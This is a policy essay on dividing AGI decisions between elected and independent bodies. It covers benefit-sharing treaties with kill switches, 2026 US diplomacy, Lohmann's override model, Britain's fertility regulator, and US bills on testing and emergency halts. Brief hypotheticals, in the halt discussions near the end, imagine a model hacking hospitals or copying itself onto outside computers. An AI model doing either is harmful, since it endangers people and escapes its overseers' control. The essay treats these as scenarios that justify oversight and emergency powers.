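The commitment problem is severe for promises to share benefits. A government may have good reasons to offer other countries part of the income from AGI, but a later government will have good reasons not to pay.

Suppose that a country with an important chip industry agrees to supply an American AGI project and not to start its own. In return it gets a share *s* of the project's income *Y*. Breaking the promise later would cost the United States an amount *r*, mainly through lost supplies and a worse reputation. A government that looks only at these amounts will keep the promise if

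*sY < r*

If the United States has promised 10 per cent of an income of 200 billion dollars a year, it saves 20 billion a year by breaking the promise, which is probably less than the cost of losing the chips. If AGI raises the income to 5 trillion dollars, it saves 500 billion. By then AGI may also have helped American firms to make the chips themselves, so *r* will have fallen while the gain from breaking the promise has grown. The partner can foresee this, so it may refuse the deal and start its own programme, even though both countries would have preferred a deal with a reliable promise.

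*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, contains the most concrete plan for making such promises hold, though Forethought presents it as tentative work in progress. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the first global system of communications satellites. The United States would found the AGI project with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban all other training of frontier models on their territory.

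The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, including releasing weights, deploying the AI and choosing its goals, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision, as could any four other founders together.

Countries outside the project that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap but restricted use of the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Together they would also own 10 per cent of the project, with half of that stake divided equally among countries and half by population.

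Forethought backs the treaty with safeguards against the United States breaking it. Half of the data centres would be in other member countries, and the leadership of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the centres. If the technology allows it, each founder would also hold one part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could use them unless six founders agreed. Forethought wants these safeguards in case the United States seizes the project after it has built AGI. They would work equally well against a later American government that wanted to stop sharing the benefits, because they would still deter it from breaking the promise after the partners' chips no longer mattered.

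Such physical safeguards make sense because the legal ones are weak. In the United States, a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress. Congress can make withdrawal harder. In 2023 it barred the president from leaving NATO without an act of Congress or the approval of two thirds of the Senate, although nobody has tested in court whether it has that power.

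Insulating the promise so thoroughly raises a serious democratic objection. Americans in 2040 might owe hundreds of billions of dollars a year under a deal that many of them were too young to vote on, and if they changed their minds, foreign governments could switch off much of their computing power. The usual reply is that every treaty and long-term debt binds future voters, which is true, but few have done so on this scale. A better reply is that people in other countries also have a claim to be heard, because their countries would have given up their own programmes in reliance on the promise and AGI would affect them too. Forethought admits that its proposed group of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population.

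Forethought's treaty would also be interim, so members could reconsider its terms. They would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat started with an interim agreement too. The United States began in 1964 with 61 per cent of the votes and accepted a much smaller maximum in the permanent agreement of 1971. This precedent is encouraging but not strong, because the United States had far less to lose from sharing satellites than it would from sharing AGI.

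The argument for insulation is therefore stronger for paying out benefits than for deciding to promise them. Elected politicians should decide whether to share, with which countries and by what formula, and the legislature should approve the result. An independent fund could then collect the money and pay it out. Its officials would have a measurable task and would not need to conduct foreign policy. Elected politicians must also decide at the start whether to build AGI jointly, because doing so gives other governments a permanent say in deployment and safety choices that voters would otherwise control through their own representatives.

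### Allies and China in 2026

So far the United States has handled access mostly through informal executive requests. Just after the June directive, Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relayed a report that even the other members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, would not get Anthropic's most advanced models. Axios reported much talk at the group's summit that week of "tech sovereignty", meaning less reliance on American companies. The US government lifted the controls two weeks later, but allies had learned they could lose access to a model overnight.

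Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar experience in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American officials had reviewed them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". The administration dropped the request less than three weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

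Protecting American networks first may have been sensible, but the request delayed safety testing by a close ally's institute. No published rule governed the request or its withdrawal. In mid-October, Conner still considered it an open question whether the government's unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The US and Chinese presidents have led their countries' AI negotiations themselves. They discussed AI at a summit in May 2026, and officials planned talks for September that would be the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and faster work on crisis communication between their militaries.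 CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) calls these useful steps but no major breakthrough.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). The next day Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade,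 tech disputes linger* (2026).

These agreements concern how to avoid accidents and war, and none of them gives China access to a model or its weights, income, or a part in building AGI. It is hard to imagine an independent agency negotiating them, since each side wanted to know what the other's leader would accept. But once an incident channel exists, engineers and duty officers could run it under fixed rules about what to report and how quickly. It would be more useful if it stayed open when the two presidents were no longer on good terms.

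## Dividing AGI decisions between elected and independent bodies

A state can consider each AGI decision separately instead of giving them all to one independent authority or keeping them all under elected control. It can also divide a single decision between two bodies. For example, it took two presidents to create the incident channel between Washington and Beijing, but engineers can run it. Many AGI decisions can be split in a similar way.

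Legislatures tend to make poor choices when they decide whether to delegate all AGI decisions together. A legislature that wants to protect testers from ministers might create an independent authority for AI and also give it power over who gets access to AGI, though nobody had argued for that. Or it might reject the authority because it doesn't want a board choosing which firms get AGI, leaving the testers working for a minister.

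### The seven decisions and four tests

The first three tests below come from the narrow view of Majone and Tucker. The fourth combines the economists' commitment problem with Pettit's concern about conflicts of interest. A "yes" to any test counts in favour of an independent body.

| Decision | Agreed aim | Measurable result | Limited distributive content | Commitment problem or conflict of interest |
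|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting safety standards | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Testing models | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Permitting training | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Permitting deployment | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Deciding access | No | No | No | Yes |
| Sharing with other states | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ordering an emergency halt | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |

Many of these entries are open to dispute. Nearly everyone wants safety standards to prevent a catastrophe, but people disagree about how much risk to accept and which lesser harms to cover. Outsiders can see whether models meet a standard, but not whether the standard is strict enough. A strict standard also favours rich developers, although its drafters could write it without knowing which developers those are.

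The only doubt about delegating testing to an independent body is whether the testers' performance can be measured. Others can check a tester's record of predicting common failures, but a tester who predicts catastrophes builds up no such record.

Decisions about whether to permit a training run do not meet the measurability criterion, because nobody finds out what a forbidden model would have been like. A single run may have little effect on who gains and who loses, but choosing which developer is allowed to train can determine who leads the industry. A rule that treated all developers alike would remove much of this effect on competition.

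People agree that deployed models should be safe but disagree about how fast to deploy them. They can count the harm from models that an authority approved, but they can't observe the benefits that refused models would have brought. The answer on distribution would change from "no" to "partly" if the legislature had already funded full compensation for those who lose out.

Access for a narrow defensive purpose could pass the first two tests, because legislators might agree on the purpose and anyone could count the flaws repaired. One part of sharing with other states also has a measurable result, because anyone can check whether promised money arrived.

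Almost everyone would agree to stop a model that was hacking into hospitals, but support would weaken if the halt lasted for months. Outsiders can check whether the developer complied, but not what would have happened without the halt. A short halt mostly harms one company and its customers, while a long one may let competitors take the company's market.

Incumbents have something to gain from all seven decisions, so the last column has the same entry in every row and the fourth test can't be used to select which ones to delegate. That test identifies decisions that incumbents should not make alone, while the other three identify those that an independent body should not make alone. Every decision in the table except testing belongs to both groups, which is the main reason to divide authority.

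### Ways to divide a decision

Under the most familiar division, the legislature sets the objective and the acceptable level of risk, and experts test whether a model stays within that level. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the American policy group ARI, divides the experts' work further. Accredited private firms might eventually check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but only the government would judge whether the framework is good enough, because that judgement affects what future rules require. The distinction is useful, but "the government" here means a federal regulator, so unelected officials would still make an important value judgement.

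A legislature can also let an independent body block the release of a model that breaks the safety standard, but not authorise a release on its own. This makes sense where a mistaken approval cannot be undone and a mistaken refusal mostly causes delay. This arrangement favours caution, which is a value judgement, so legislators should choose it deliberately.

A third arrangement requires approval from both an elected and an independent body. Suppose each body would approve 20 per cent of dangerous models and refuse 10 per cent of safe ones. If their mistakes are independent, together they will approve only 4 per cent of dangerous models but refuse 19 per cent of safe ones. If both rely on the same test report, their mistakes will mostly coincide and the second approval will add little protection. The elected body contributes most when it considers something the independent body doesn't, such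 as whether the public wants the model.

Powers can also expire unless somebody renews them. Under ARI's plan, an emergency order lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it, and the whole scheme ends after nine years unless Congress reauthorises it. Nine years is a long time in AI, since researchers introduced the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, only about nine years ago. A legislature could instead give the agency a long life but make the most important numbers in its mandate, such as the acceptable level of risk, expire every year or two. The agency would then keep its testing staff, and legislators would have to regularly reconsider the standards it tests against.

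### Lohmann's costly override

Elected politicians can also keep the power to override an independent body openly. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) explains why an override should be possible but costly. Her model adds a step to the inflation game of Barro, Gordon and Rogoff:

1. The government appoints a central banker who cares more about inflation than it does, and the law fixes a cost *c* of overriding her.
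2. The public forms its expectation of inflation and fixes wages.
3. A shock hits the economy, and the banker chooses inflation.
4. The government accepts her choice, or pays *c* and sets inflation itself.

If the government would prefer inflation of π\* and the banker chooses π, accepting her choice costs the government an extra

*½(1 + λ)(π − π\*)²*

where λ is again the weight on output. It will override her only if this is more than *c*. She is therefore safe as long as her choice is within √(2*c*/(1 + λ)) of what the government wants.

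As in the earlier examples, λ is 0.5 and the output target is 4 above normal. Suppose the banker cares only about inflation, and a crisis reduces output by 8 in one year out of 20. If overriding her adds 3 to the government's loss, it will not do so as long as she keeps inflation within 2 percentage points of the rate it prefers. In an ordinary year the government prefers inflation of about 1.4%, so she can keep it at zero. In a crisis it prefers about 4%, so she has to allow 2%.

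| Arrangement | Inflation in an ordinary year | Inflation in a crisis | Output in a crisis | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government decides | 2.1 | 4.7 | −5.5 | 7.8 |
| The banker decides, with no override | 0 | 0 | −8 | 5.6 |
| The banker decides, with an override that costs 3 | 0 | 2.0 | −6.1 | 5.4 |

The government never overrides her, because she concedes just enough to prevent it. If the cost of an override fell to 0.75, she would have to allow inflation of about 0.6 even in ordinary years, and if it were zero, the government would in effect set inflation itself. Lohmann shows that the best cost is above zero but finite. In politics, the cost comes mostly from having to act publicly and defend the decision.

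For AGI, the central bank override should apply only to decisions that follow from a finding, such as whether a model may go into use, and not to the finding itself. A central banker who yields to ministers in a crisis changes a policy, which is the purpose of the override, but a tester who yields falsifies a measurement. For example, a tester who expects ministers to overrule a risk estimate of 1.2 per cent might report 0.9 per cent, just under a legal limit of 1 per cent. The public would then get a dangerous model and a false estimate of its risk, and no minister would have to defend the decision to allow it.

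#### Override clauses in New Zealand and Britain

The Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989 required the bank to keep prices stable. It also let ministers substitute a different economic objective for up to twelve months at a time, but only through a formal order that they had to publish and put before parliament.

The Bank of England Act 1998 lets the Treasury issue an order directing the bank on monetary policy if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require this. The Treasury must consult the governor first. The order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months even if they do.

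Neither country's government has used these powers, even during the 2008 financial crisis. This is weak evidence that the banks were fully independent, since Lohmann's model predicts the same record for a bank that quietly gives in to its government.

New Zealand's clause let ministers change the central bank's aim but not set interest rates, while Britain's lets them dictate the policy itself. Applied to AGI, a clause like New Zealand's would let ministers openly raise the acceptable level of risk for a year, and the new limit would apply to every developer. A clause like Britain's would let them order the release of one company's model. The New Zealand version is therefore safer where favouritism is the main worry.

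### Britain's fertility regulator

Since 1991 the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) has licensed British fertility clinics and research on human embryos. Ministers appoint its members, but its chair can't be a doctor or an embryo researcher, and people from those fields must be a minority of the other members. Parliament wrote the main moral limits into law. For example, the HFEA can't allow anyone to keep a human embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days.

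Britain's handling of mitochondrial donation illustrates the division between elected and independent bodies. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, carry a few genes that children inherit from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause severe or fatal disease. Doctors can prevent this by moving the parents' main genetic material into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria. The child then has DNA from three people, and a daughter can pass the donor's DNA on to her own children. British law banned the treatment, but a 2008 amendment let ministers lift the ban if both houses of Parliament agreed.

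1. An expert panel that the HFEA convened reviewed the science in 2011, 2013 and 2014. It found no evidence that the techniques were unsafe, but asked for more experiments. The HFEA also consulted the public.
2. In February 2015 the House of Commons voted to allow the treatment by 382 to 128, and the House of Lords by 280 to 48. MPs voted according to their consciences, without party instructions.
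3. The HFEA still waited for more evidence. It approved cautious use in December 2016 and licensed a clinic in Newcastle in March 2017.
4. The clinic needs the HFEA's approval for each patient. In July 2025 doctors reported that eight babies had been born.

Parliament decided whether doctors might make a change that future generations would inherit, and the HFEA decided whether a particular clinic could do it safely. Neither could have started the treatment alone. A legislature could treat AGI similarly by voting on categories, such as models able to replace an AI company's whole research staff, and leaving decisions about individual models to an agency. The legislature would need only a few votes, each on a question that a non-specialist can understand.

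The division worked less well when science produced something that Parliament had not clearly foreseen. In 2006 two research teams asked to put human genetic material into cows' eggs, hoping to obtain stem cells from the resulting embryos. The HFEA had to work out whether the law covered these embryos. It consulted the public, agreed in principle, and issued licences in January 2008. An unelected body had therefore made the moral choice before MPs voted on it that May, when they happened to agree with the HFEA and rejected a ban by 336 to 176.

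This would happen more often with AGI, because the technology changes faster than embryology and often surprises the people who build it. The law could require the agency to refer any new category back to the legislature and approve nothing in it until the legislature votes. Developers would then have a reason to ask for a vote early.

### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

Several Americans have proposed bodies to make some of these decisions, but Congress had enacted none of their plans by early December 2026. The plans differ mainly in which decisions they would delegate, who would make those decisions, and who could dismiss the people in charge.

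#### An expert board for a government project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes the most ambitious delegation, which would apply if the US government built AGI itself. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority. The project would need the board's approval to train a model at a new scale of computing power, and to use a finished model internally for research. At each checkpoint, the builders would have to present evidence that going further was safe, and the board could approve only by a supermajority.

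Halting would be much easier. Even a junior engineer could stop a training run, though longer pauses would need more senior approval. The president could also halt the project alone, but would need the board's approval to authorise its riskiest steps. This is a sensible arrangement for a government that wants AGI for itself.

Hastings-Woodhouse tries to confine the board to technical safety and leave strategy, including negotiations with rivals, to other officials. But she would also have the board set the acceptable level of risk, the choice that elected officials most need to make. She concedes that no clear line separates safety from strategy, since fear of a competitor could affect how much risk the board tolerates. Congress could partly solve this problem by setting the risk limit itself.

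She models appointments on existing nuclear safety bodies, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. After *Slaughter*, the president could probably also dismiss the board's members. A president who wanted the next training run to go ahead could then replace the members blocking it.

#### A commission

In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, proposes a five-member commission. It would write rules, investigate companies, impose penalties and issue emergency orders. Sunstein leaves open whether it should also license models. He would generally require the commission to weigh costs against benefits when it writes rules, and would have Congress spell out that requirement in "a sentence or two", which is very little guidance for a decision about catastrophic risk.

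He thinks the commission should in principle be independent, but that Congress probably lacks the power to make it so. As a substitute, the president might publicly promise to dismiss members only for good cause. Nobody could enforce the promise, but in Lohmann's terms it would raise the political cost of interfering, and even a small cost is better than none. It would help least against a president who doesn't mind breaking promises in public.

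#### A private body under public supervision

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body, funded by American brokers, that writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Google adopted this structure in its June 2026 framework for AI, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, argued for it again in July. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the plan would have developers submit their models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of deployment in the United States.

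The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, helped to develop a similar plan. According to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, the new body would report to the SEC, whereas in Gadinis's plan it would report to a Treasury official. This difference matters less after *Slaughter*, because the president can dismiss the heads of both the SEC and the Treasury. The report leaves unclear how the body would be funded and what assessments it would make. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the administration circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory body internally, but the effort stalled.

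*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives the most detailed version. Every frontier developer would have to follow the body's rules, and models would have to pass its safety evaluations before being deployed, even internally. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on its board by two or three. A new independent governor would need majority support from both groups, so that neither could pack the board. A federal supervisor would have to approve every rule, could veto new governors, and could write a rule itself if the body failed to.

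Only the board could remove its own members, which Thomas sees as the strongest protection from partisan control that *Slaughter* leaves available. In this respect, members would be better protected than the Federal Reserve's governors, whom the president can dismiss for cause. But developers would elect nearly half the board and could block independent candidates, so the board would be more independent of politicians than of the industry.

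The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry funding to banks paying the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 crisis. It recommends that AI companies should not pay for defining "safe", although they could pay for shared testing equipment. That division is roughly right, because a private board has a better claim to run tests than to set the limit on risk.

#### Testing without a power to block

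OpenAI's framework delegates much less. Once a federal centre had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before public release. The centre could recommend changes but not approve or block a release. Developers would make that decision, and would have to publish the centre's findings and how they had responded. If the centre missed its deadline, they could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the requirement would therefore be binding only when the centre could finish its evaluations on time. A president or Congress could weaken the requirement by cutting the centre's budget.

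OpenAI also wants democratic processes to settle the pace of AI, but its plan doesn't let any elected body set that pace. Politicians would get better information, and the company that profits from each release would still decide whether to make it. Anthropic, which published its own framework in June, goes further and accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe deployment.

#### Bills in Congress

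*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would have Congress itself make the biggest decision, whether to allow superintelligence, by banning it. The bill defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so the ban would cover what most people call AGI. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules. Experts would only advise this agency.

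This is the clearest case of legislators deciding whether anyone should build AGI, as Lazar and Pascal want them to. The pause is less clearly under legislators' control, because a president could prolong it by not staffing the agency or end it early by having the agency write weak rules.

Two Republicans introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with Democratic support, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill gives most of the work to the Commerce Department. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an under secretary would write minimum safety requirements and license private verifiers, and the largest developers would have to hire one to assess them continuously. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that a single line among the bill's definitions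 creates the under secretary's post. The commerce secretary would fill it, with no stated role for the Senate.

Under the bill, verifiers judge whether a developer's precautions make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a value judgment as well as a technical one, because a private firm must decide how many lives to risk for benefits such as a new medicine or a richer economy. If the legislature set a numerical limit on risk, the verifier would have a much narrower task.

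The FRONTIER Act handles emergencies more carefully. The commerce secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The secretary would have to state the reasons for each order, defend them at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and send every order to Congress. The developer could also go to court. No federal official could restrict a model on these grounds in any other way. If the bill had been law in June 2026, Anthropic would have received reasons and a hearing, unless the government had relied on another ground, such as espionage.

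Two other House plans deal with halts. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). On 19 November, three representatives from both parties released an outline of a SAFE AI Act with targeted emergency powers and outside checks on developers. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says the sponsors were still taking advice on the text. The SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stricter rules, whereas the FRONTIER Act would stop them from adding their own duties on audits, transparency and incident reports.

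A narrower bill, which would put the federal AI standards centre into law, has moved further. The House science committee advanced it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

#### Who would decide, and who could dismiss them

| Proposal | Decisions it delegates | To whom | Who could dismiss them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings-Woodhouse's board | Acceptable risk, training and internal use in a government project | Technical experts | Probably the president |
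| Sunstein's commission | Rules and emergency halts, perhaps licences | Five commissioners | The president, unless he keeps a promise not to |
| Thomas's FINRA-style body | Standards, testing and clearance for deployment | A private board | Only the board |
| OpenAI's framework | Testing | A federal centre | The president or his appointees |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Enforcing the ban, and rules for other advanced AI | A cabinet-level agency | The president |
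| FRONTIER Act | Standards, checks on developers and emergency halts | Commerce officials and private verifiers | The president or the commerce secretary, for the officials |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Emergency halts | The homeland security secretary | The president |

Testing suits an independent body best, but only the FINRA-style body would clearly put it outside the president's control, and that body would also set the standards. The three listed plans that delegate emergency halts all give that power to officials the president can dismiss, even though incumbents have an obvious interest in whose model is halted. None of them sets rules for choosing which firms get a powerful model early or for giving one to an ally. If Congress passed any of these plans unchanged, the developers and the president would still largely make those decisions themselves.

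### When an expert finding settles the political question

Any division of this kind assumes that politicians can hear the experts' finding and still decide freely, which critics can reasonably doubt. A minister who releases a model that the experts rated too dangerous will take all the blame if it causes a disaster. A minister who refuses a model that they rated safe enough will have to explain the loss of jobs and medicines without an official finding to cite. The safest course for the minister is to follow the experts, who then end up making the decision that the law reserved for the minister.

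Some of this pressure is desirable, since an override that politicians could use without political consequences would give the public no protection. Politicians also resist experts more often than the objection suggests. President Carter sent fuel to India after the nuclear commissioners had unanimously refused a licence, and 128 MPs voted against mitochondrial donation although the scientific panel had found no evidence of danger.

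The pressure also eases if the testers publish their range of estimates instead of only a pass or fail, because the remaining choice is then visibly political. It eases even more if legislators set the limit before any model is awaiting approval, because they then have no test result to blame for their choice.

The objection remains strong when the evidence is secret. If only the testers and a few ministers can see how the testers reached a finding, nobody else can tell which part of it was a judgement about values. Secret reports to legislative committees that employ their own testers would help here too.

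### Emergencies

A crisis may leave no time to divide a decision among several bodies. If a model is copying itself onto outside computers, somebody has to act within hours or minutes, before a legislature can meet or a court can hold a hearing. Whoever acts first may keep that power after the crisis ends. A 1976 US law meant to limit national emergencies requires Congress to consider ending each one every six months, but Congress has mostly ignored this duty. Presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran every year since 1979.

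The FRONTIER Act's time limits have a similar weakness, because the secretary who issued an order would also make the new finding needed to renew it. ARI's plan is better on this point, since the government has to persuade a court after 72 hours. A legislature could go further and require wider consent for longer halts. The testing agency might order the first three days, a court might allow another month, and anything longer would need a legislative vote. Each body would decide a question it can reasonably judge. The agency would decide whether there are signs of danger, the court whether the evidence is strong enough, and the legislature whether the country should do without the model.

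This sequence works only if a short halt does little harm, which won't always be true. Hospitals or power grids may come to depend on a model, and switching it off could then kill people. The agency would need to know about such uses in advance and have the power to order something milder than a complete shutdown, such as blocking one dangerous ability.

An emergency can also create pressure to release a model. During a large cyberattack, a government might want to use an untested model that could repair the country's networks. An agency that could halt models but not permit them would have a strong reason to refuse, because it would be legally accountable only for the model's dangers. Elected politicians should be able to override the agency openly for a few weeks. Because the override can expire only if the model can still be withdrawn, it should allow use only on servers that the developer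 or the government controls. It should never allow anyone to publish the weights or give them to another state.
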